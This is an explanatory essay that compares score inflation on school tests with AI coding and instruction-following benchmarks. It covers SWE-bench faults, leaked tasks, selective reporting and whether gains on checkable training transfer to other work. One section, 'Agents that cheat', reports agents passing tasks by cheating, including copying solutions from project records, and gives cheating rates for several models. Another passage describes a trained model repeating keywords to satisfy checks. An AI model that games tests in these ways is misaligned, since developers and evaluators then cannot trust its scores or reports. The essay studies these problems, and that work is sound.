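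NAEP is also a much less precise check than its reputation suggests. The reliability of its two-year state trends since 2015 is only 0.45, which means that 45% of the variation between measured trends reflects real differences. The rest is error, mostly because NAEP tests a sample of pupils. The typical error in one state's trend is 0.047 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap researchers are trying to detect. A two-year comparison in one state therefore can't reliably reveal an ordinary amount of inflation, but an average over hundreds of comparisons can, because most of the errors cancel out.

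State tests have almost no sampling error, since nearly every pupil takes them, but they do have linking error. Each year's test contains new questions, and the state uses a small set of repeated questions to put the years on one scale. If the repeated questions are unrepresentative, the state's average moves, however many pupils took the test. States don't publish the size of this error, so Reardon and colleagues estimated it from how differently scores moved in different grades of the same state. Their assumption about this error greatly affects how closely the two tests appear to agree.

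| Assumed linking error in state trends | Reliability of state trends | Correlation between true state and NAEP trends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Low estimate | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| High estimate | 0.49 | 0.83 |

These figures cover the period since 2015. For the full period since 2009, the correlation is 0.45 if there is no linking error, which the researchers consider implausible. With a more realistic error, states that improve more on one test usually improve more on the other, so state scores contain a good deal of real information despite the gap.

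The gap itself does not depend on this assumption. It also barely changed when Reardon and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, moving from 0.045–0.049 in the May version to 0.047–0.051. Their estimate of NAEP's reliability since 2015 changed more, from 0.38 to 0.45.

### Why the average is smaller than the famous cases

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers reported the results. In Texas reading, the gap over four years was 0.18 standard deviations for white pupils and as much as 0.34 for black and Hispanic pupils. That is 0.09 to 0.17 per two years, roughly two to three times the recent average. This is a large difference, but describing it as "two to six times NAEP's gain" makes it sound larger.

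Researchers also tend to study places where something looks wrong. Texas attracted attention because its gains were extraordinary, whereas the 2026 study includes every state with usable data. An average also hides the worst cases. The variances Reardon and colleagues report imply that the true gap varies across states with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05, so a gap of 0.1 in a particular state and subject would not be unusual, nor would a gap of zero.

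The gap may also have shrunk over time. Ho found an average gap of 0.08 per two years in 26 states between 2003 and 2005. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems, and the average gap in the four states with two-year trends was also 0.08. Federal penalties have since become more flexible, through waivers from 2011 and a new law in 2015. This may have reduced the pressure to raise scores, though no one has shown that it explains any narrowing of the gap.

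Inflation may also be worst when a test is new and teachers are still learning what tends to appear on it. The results from Kentucky and from the district that changed its test fit this explanation, but the recent evidence is weak. Many states introduced new tests around 2015, yet the gap between 2015 and 2017 was only 0.036, smaller than in the next two years.

### Other explanations for the gap

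State tests and NAEP may measure different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement between their results. For example, if a state teaches more statistics and tests it heavily, pupils' real gains in statistics will raise their state scores more than their NAEP scores. State English tests sometimes include skills that NAEP's reading test leaves out, and the correlation between state and NAEP trends since 2015 was lower for eighth-grade reading (0.35) than for eighth-grade mathematics (0.65), before allowing for linking error. But different content can't easily explain why the district's pupils did worse in 1990 on a test that their predecessors had taken four years earlier. Klein and colleagues also question this explanation for Texas, asking how different reading and mathematics could be there from the rest of the country.

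Pupils may also not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. This would lower NAEP scores, but it would reduce the gain only if pupils' effort fell over time. Koretz and colleagues checked for low effort by giving some pupils a parallel form of the district's own test, with different questions but the same content and format. This form had no consequences for anyone, yet the results were within one month of the official scores. Pupils had taken the official test a few weeks earlier, and that practice could have hidden a small loss of effort, but probably not one large enough to explain a difference of six or seven months.

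Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, accepts that score inflation is common but blames lax security. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review of a later book by Koretz, Phelps (2017) cites John Cannell, a doctor who found in the 1980s that every state using nationally normed tests was reporting above-average results. Phelps says almost none of those tests had formal stakes. Schools reused the same questions for years, and teachers could read them beforehand. Phelps adds that the test in the 1991 study had no stakes either.

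This is a serious objection, because NAEP has both lower stakes and tighter security than most state tests, and we can't tell from a gap between the two which difference caused it. Phelps is also right that inflation doesn't require formal penalties, but some of the disagreement is about what counts as a stake. He attributes the inflation in Cannell's tests to administrators using the scores as evidence of their own success, which is a reward that depends on the score even if no law provides it. The 1991 district published its schools' results, and Koretz and colleagues described its test as one that people perceived as high-stakes.

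Pupils did about equally well on the official test and the parallel form, which had different questions. This is also evidence that teachers had not leaked the official questions, since a leak should have made scores noticeably higher on the official test. Unless teachers had seen both forms, they must have been preparing pupils for the test's general style and content. Texas published its questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next year, so teachers could study the usual patterns without breaking any rules. However, Texas teachers gave the test to their own pupils, an arrangement of the kind Phelps criticizes.

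Phelps also disputes that tests sample a subject at all, because developers usually write at least one item for every standard. His example is a standard on adding two-digit numbers. One item can cover that standard, but there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the item writer can set them out in columns, in a row or in a story. A test can therefore include every standard and still be predictable. Phelps replies that good item writers vary their questions. Where they do, pupils will need the Pythagorean theorem to find the third side of a right triangle. But if the sides are still 3, 4 and 5, pupils can answer from memory, even when the questions are new and kept secure.

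## How AI benchmark scores come apart from usefulness

AI benchmarks can mislead in a similar way, since an AI system can write code that passes a benchmark's tests but that a software project would reject. Software benchmarks are the best-documented case, because experienced programmers have reviewed both the passing code and the tests.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Open-source software projects publish their code, along with a list of bugs and requests from users. Anyone can propose a change to address one, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned past changes of this kind into a test for language models.

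The researchers started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python software projects. They kept a change only if the maintainers had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, and it altered the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran those tests with and without each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

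An AI agent gets the bug report and all the project's code as it stood before the repair, 438,000 lines on average. It doesn't see the tests or the human programmer's solution. When the agent submits its change, the grader runs the tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it, along with others (a median of 51 per task) that check that the rest of the software still works. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. The projects' own programmers had already written the tests, so automatic grading took little extra work to set up.

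In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some failures were due to faulty tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it became standard for developers to report a score on this set when they released a model. The best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026.

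The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of programming. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from a single project, Django, a tool for building websites. About 87% are bug fixes, and the engineers who reviewed the tasks thought that someone familiar with the code could finish 91% of them in under an hour.

### Passing code that maintainers reject

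METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has twice compared automatic scores with the judgement of people who read the code. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, looking for anything that would stop a maintainer from accepting them, and found that none was ready to use.

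Only four of those changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems, such as being hard to maintain. One didn't do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the time human programmers had taken on the study's tasks, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

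Four changes are too few to estimate how often passing code is unusable. If half of all passing changes were ready to use, there would still be a 6% chance of drawing four that weren't. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent that it had done little to improve.

METR published a much larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the changes had passed the automatic tests.

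Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so some of their rejections would be weak evidence about the AI. To allow for this, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would accept its changes on 25%. The uncorrected gap is 35 points. The correction divides 25 by 0.68, which gives about 37 and reduces the gap to 23 points. In the real results, acceptance was on average 35 points below the automatic score before the correction and 24 points below it afterwards.

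The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change by mistake as a good human one. The correction could be too small if maintainers recognized some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason. But a plausible amount of inconsistency in their decisions wouldn't remove a 24-point gap with a standard error of only 2.7.

Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed every test. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, so models can get better at things the tests don't check.

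METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old.

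It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Across all five models, automatic scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

A gap like this can exist even if no developer has tried to raise the score, because the tests never checked documentation or style. The tests also did not reliably check whether the code worked.

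### Tests that are too strict or too weak

In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, didn't solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. One task is to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer happened to choose, so an agent fails if it solves the problem with a function of any other name. In other tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

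OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5–10% were faulty.

In METR's study, maintainers looked at failed changes on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected acceptable work. The two results can both be true despite seeming to conflict, because an agent can fail an unfair test and also write code that a maintainer would reject. METR's sample was also small and didn't concentrate on the hardest tasks.

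OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that Deng, Da and colleagues designed to avoid the known problems (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Its tasks are larger, with human solutions averaging 107 lines compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. People rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements so that agents wouldn't fail for lack of information.

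Within months, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues' paper lists a best score of 43.6%, so the size of the rise depends on the starting point. OpenAI then audited these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 27.4% of the benchmark to be broken. In the second, engineers reviewed the same suspicious tasks and judged 34.1% of the benchmark to be broken.

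Some of the tests were still too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tests were too weak and accepted incomplete work.

OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, but an outside critic had found similar faults months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude, and often found tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register on a website without an email address, but the tests supply one every time. In another, the tests preserve a mistake from the original project, so only a wrong answer can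 pass.

Tests that are too strict lower scores and tests that are too weak raise them, so a flawed benchmark doesn't always inflate scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and one system can really solve 60% of them while another can solve 90%. For simplicity, assume that both systems fail any test that is too strict and pass any test that is too weak.

| Faulty tasks out of 100 | Score of the weaker system | Score of the stronger system |
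|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 |
| 30 too strict | 42 | 63 |
| 30 too weak | 72 | 93 |
| 15 of each | 57 | 78 |

With 15 of each, the weaker system's score is nearly right, but only because the errors happen to cancel. In every row with faulty tasks, the difference between the systems shrinks from 30 points to 21, because both systems get the same result on those tasks.

In practice, models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means it passed 587 of 731 tasks. If the 200 tasks flagged as broken in the first audit really are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks in the first audit and about 69 in the engineers' review. The model must therefore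 have passed some tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions. It may have guessed the missing details or already known them.

### Training for the test

Education researchers' categories of test preparation are useful for sorting the reasons a benchmark score can rise faster than usefulness. Reallocation is the easiest to recognize. Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training tasks alongside SWE-bench, taken from 37 other Python projects to avoid overlap with the projects in the test. Later tools do this on a larger scale. One of them, SWE-smith, generates SWE-bench-style tasks for both training and evaluation (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026).

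Training a model on such tasks can make it better at fixing bugs, but leading developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell what they neglected in favor of these tasks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct experimental evidence from a different kind of benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained a model on a fixed budget and varied the share of its training data that came from the Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

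Coaching, which in schools means practising incidental features of a test, also has a counterpart in the choice of an AI agent's scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. Brand and Denain tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own scaffold and got 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the same model with a different scaffold. A custom scaffold raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%.

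Some of the score gain from a better scaffold is real. Some models in Brand and Denain's tests failed tasks because they couldn't use the tools that the scaffold provided, much as a pupil might fail because of an unfamiliar answer sheet. A better scaffold fixes that, and customers benefit too if the product they buy includes it. But Brand and Denain see a risk that a developer will tune a scaffold to SWE-bench Verified and it will work less well on other code, which would make the gain misleading.

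### Leaked tasks

SWE-bench's tasks come from public websites that also host the solutions, so both can accidentally end up in a model's training data.

This didn't seem to matter much at first. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on tasks from before and after the start of 2023, but those models could solve very few tasks from either period.

By 2026 there was strong evidence that benchmark tasks had leaked into training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in SWE-benchVerified. One task was to stop Django from searching its database for a user when nobody had supplied a username. Given part of a sentence from the task description, GPT-5.2 produced the original programmer's two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another project word for word. OpenAI found that every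 model it tested could reproduce the solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models have prior knowledge of benchmark tasks. Experts revealed each task to a model bit by bit and noted when it mentioned something they hadn't yet told it. Every model tested showed some sign of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases in which the model only named the right file, which a good guess might explain. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual solution or the tests, which are much harder to guess.

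The researchers then checked whether familiarity affected scores. They disguised each project by rewording the bug report, changing the names in the code, reordering it and rewriting some of it, while keeping its behaviour the same. For example, they could rename `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite`. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points for the four models tested. Scores on tasks newer than the models did not fall, which suggests that the disguise itself hadn't made the work harder.

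Part of the lost advantage was legitimate, since a programmer who knows Django well also works faster on Django. But that knowledge doesn't help a company whose code has never been public. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 15.7% of a separate set built from start-ups' private code. Leaks may explain some of the gap, although the start-ups' code could also be harder to work with.

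A strict test can also favor models that have seen a leaked solution. If the test requires a name that the task description doesn't include, such a model can pass while an equally good model that hasn't seen the solution fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which made up about 6 points of its score. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't mention, and came close to identifying the version of Django that introduced it.

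### Agents that cheat

Cheating in the school studies mostly meant teachers changing pupils' answers or telling them the correct ones. An AI agent can cheat by itself, even against its developer's wishes, if it finds a way to pass a task without doing the work. The nearest equivalent in a school is a pupil who copies from a neighbour.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

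The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. This finding doesn't show how much cheating raises benchmark scores, because an attempt may fail or the evaluator may catch it. AISI explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read through the records of each run to keep cheating out of the published results.

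Without checks for cheating, benchmark scores can greatly overstate skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models' attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill.

Cheating has affected software benchmarks too. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records. When it substituted another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new benchmark differs in other ways, so copying may not be the only reason for the change.

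### Publishing only the best result

A score can also mislead even when every result is accurate. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, but they supported their claim with an experiment.

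Researchers entered the same model twice, under different names, on a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the difference came only from which users voted and which opponents the copies faced. A company that could publish only the higher score would gain several places by luck.

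The advantage grows with the number of attempts. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the typical error is about 11 points. If the errors are also normally distributed, the best of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 17, and the best of 27 about 22.

Meta's 27 versions weren't necessarily identical, so the one with the highest score may also have been better than the others. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. When they entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between. Some of that difference was probably real and some luck, but a reader who sees only the published score can't separate the two.

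Selective reporting is the only one of these causes with no counterpart in school accountability. An applicant to an American university can resit an admissions test and send only the best result, but a school under No Child Left Behind could not enter 27 versions of the same class and report the results of only one.

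## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to the rest

Measurability bias in AI would matter much less if training on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else. For example, a model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics may also give better advice about a mortgage, even if nobody can measure the quality of that advice well.

This objection holds only if progress on checkable tasks also helps with the others, as reading lessons may have helped with science in American schools.

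Even when training on a checkable task improves other abilities, training on those abilities directly may improve them more. Suppose a month of training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by ten points and the quality of its advice by two, while a month of training on advice would have raised the quality of its advice by eight. If the developer wanted better advice, choosing mathematics left the quality of that advice six points lower than it could have been.

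There are three separate questions: whether the measured gain is real, whether it carries over to other tasks, and whether effort spent elsewhere would have achieved more. There is good evidence on the first question for mathematics, but only partial evidence on the second. Most of the evidence on the third comes from experiments with small models.

### Mathematics, where checking is reliable

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from accepted rules. Unlike software tests, which can miss faults, a proof checker examines the whole proof, so training a model to pass this check is very close to training it to prove theorems.

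By this standard, AI's recent gains in mathematics are real. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI systems, and people working closely with them, solving dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

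In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the released results were full solutions, another 27% settled special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct, whereas publishing only the best of many attempts inflates a leaderboard score.

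Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but Leech and colleagues point out that a mathematician still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

Some parts of mathematics are easier to check than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems so that a program can check any proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows. A program that checks whether a new theory explains why a theorem is true would be much harder to write.

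*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that machines now produce "the countable part of mathematics", meaning theorems, proofs and refutations, while the real product is human understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson is more enthusiastic about the results but also cares about understanding. He knows of no direct practical use for the results yet, and expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in all 372 papers. The proofs are a gain either way, but part of their value depends on human understanding, which Lean doesn't check.

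### What correlated scores can show

A model that is good at proving theorems may not be good at other tasks. One way to investigate is to see whether the same models do well on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

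Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The first such sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Psychologists have long studied a similar pattern in people. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has.

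Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all the tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks or developers improve each separately. Suppose a developer releases three models in three years, with mathematics scores of 20, 50 and 80 and writing scores of 30, 50 and 70. The models rank in the same order on both tests, even if separate teams worked on mathematics and writing and neither team's work helped the other's. Scores on different benchmarks therefore tend to be highly correlated when the models compared come from very different dates, as Epoch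 AI acknowledges.

A second, much weaker component gives some support to the contingent view. It separates models that are good at operating a computer, such as several Claude models from 2024 and 2025, from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, such as GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence because the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

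The benchmarks are also mostly checkable, which is a more basic problem. The twelve with the most weight in the main component cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and games, and none tests tact or the quality of advice. A common factor in those scores can't show whether tact also depends on that factor.

### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments can test directly whether gains carry over. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The training method seemed to make the biggest difference, so the researchers trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways.

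Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching verifiably correct answers itself. Each score below is an average of four tests.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning, such as coding and science | Other tasks, such as answering questions about a text |
|---|---|---|---|
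| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, mathematics only | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, mathematics only | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(For reinforcement learning on other reasoning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation improved reasoning but made performance on the other tasks much worse. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to both, although 60% of the improvement on the other tasks came from a single test of conversational question answering. The score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

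Other researchers are less optimistic about reinforcement learning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that it does less damage than imitation, but that gains outside mathematics "remain limited". *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that it mainly restores abilities lost during earlier imitation training. Restoration can't explain the result in the table, because Huan and colleagues started from a model that had not been through that stage. But it may explain some of the apparent spillover in models trained in several stages.

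### From coding to office work

The tests in those studies mostly have definite answers, whereas much paid work consists of long tasks with many requirements. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks with hidden checks. The reward was the share of the requested checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if a change to existing software broke something the tests protected.

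The trained model improved on all six other coding benchmarks the researchers tried. On SWE-Bench Pro, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems, it solved five of 20 tasks instead of one.

Before this training, the model's typical failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the target tests. In the cases the researchers read, the trained model was better at remembering every requirement, testing its work and leaving the rest of the software intact. They concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming. Such habits could plausibly help with a report or a budget, but all six benchmarks involved code or command-line work. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

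There is evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), also from Mehta and colleagues' group, describes training a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and other office tools, none of them software engineering. It reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The two kinds of work therefore seem to share some skills, but this doesn't show how much coding practice would improve an office assistant.

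In another case, training on coding tasks had almost no effect on other abilities. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, includes a stage of about 4,000 tasks for coding agents. During that stage, the model's IFEval score fell by 0.48 points and its score on a mathematics competition by 0.20. The stage was short, so longer training might have had a larger effect in either direction.

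### When training on the check makes replies worse

IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues built as a successor to IFEval, tests a much smaller step. It measures whether models that follow one set of checkable instructions can also follow another. The researchers wrote 58 new types of instruction, some based on what users said they had tried. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question. They combined the instructions with real user requests to make 300 prompts.

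In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of instruction but not how to follow precise instructions in general. Some of the gap is probably due to difficulty, because the researchers chose challenging instructions for IFBench.

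Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the best result on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, 83.3%, and two other models scored 82.9%. Models may have become better at following unfamiliar instructions, or developers may have trained them on the types of instructions in IFBench too.

When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model on checkable instructions, the training had both a positive and a negative spillover. They tested the model on IFBench, which contains none of the instruction types it had practised. To measure the effect on ordinary replies, they used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's.

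| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for checkable instructions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for general quality as well | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model became much better at checkable instructions it had not practised, but its ordinary replies became worse. A conflict within the prompt can't easily explain this decline, because AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, mostly without unusual constraints. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, also rated replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts, ignoring the added instructions, and gave higher ratings to those the model wrote before the training.

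In an extreme case, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include several keywords and highlight some text. The trained model responded by repeating the highlighted keywords over and over.

shash42 recommends asking what a model trained to score 90% on a benchmark would still be unable to do. This model scored 92.2 on IFEval and could still fail to answer a question about flower prices.

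The last row of the table shows a partial solution. A reply that passed the checks earned an extra point if a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored it high enough, and lost half a point otherwise. This preserved most of the quality of ordinary replies, but the gain on IFBench shrank from about 19 points to less than five.

### What the same effort could achieve elsewhere

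Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closest to answering the third question. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same reinforcement learning method and number of steps, varying only the prompts and the reward. Some copies were trained on competition mathematics and others on open-ended conversation. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole reply without seeing a correct answer.

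| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, scored by a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
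| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice on checkable mathematics clearly improved conversation, but it produced only 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that conversation practice did, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. In the other direction, conversation practice produced 93% of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in coding.

A developer who looked only at the mathematics and coding scores would choose the checkable training, which is 0.6 points better on each, and would give up 31 points on AlpacaEval. The developer would see real gains that spread to other work and have no reason to suspect the loss.

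More checkable practice didn't close the gap. Another model, trained with an automatic verifier on 46 times as many questions from a range of subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues' model scored 34.8 with only 1,000 conversation prompts and a quarter of the training steps. However, checkable practice still had a small advantage on the hardest mathematics, with a score of 14.3 on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, compared with 11.7 for conversation practice.

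This positive spillover seems to conflict with the harm that Pyatkin and colleagues found, but the two experiments started from different points. Pyatkin and colleagues' model had already learned to converse, while Yin and colleagues' untrained model scored only 4.3 on AlpacaEval and had much to gain from almost any practice. When Yin and colleagues gave checkable mathematics to a copy that had already practised conversation, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score barely changed. The spillover may therefore be largest early in training and later disappear or turn negative. The type of check probably matters too, since including a required keyword can spoil a reply, whereas getting a sum right does not.

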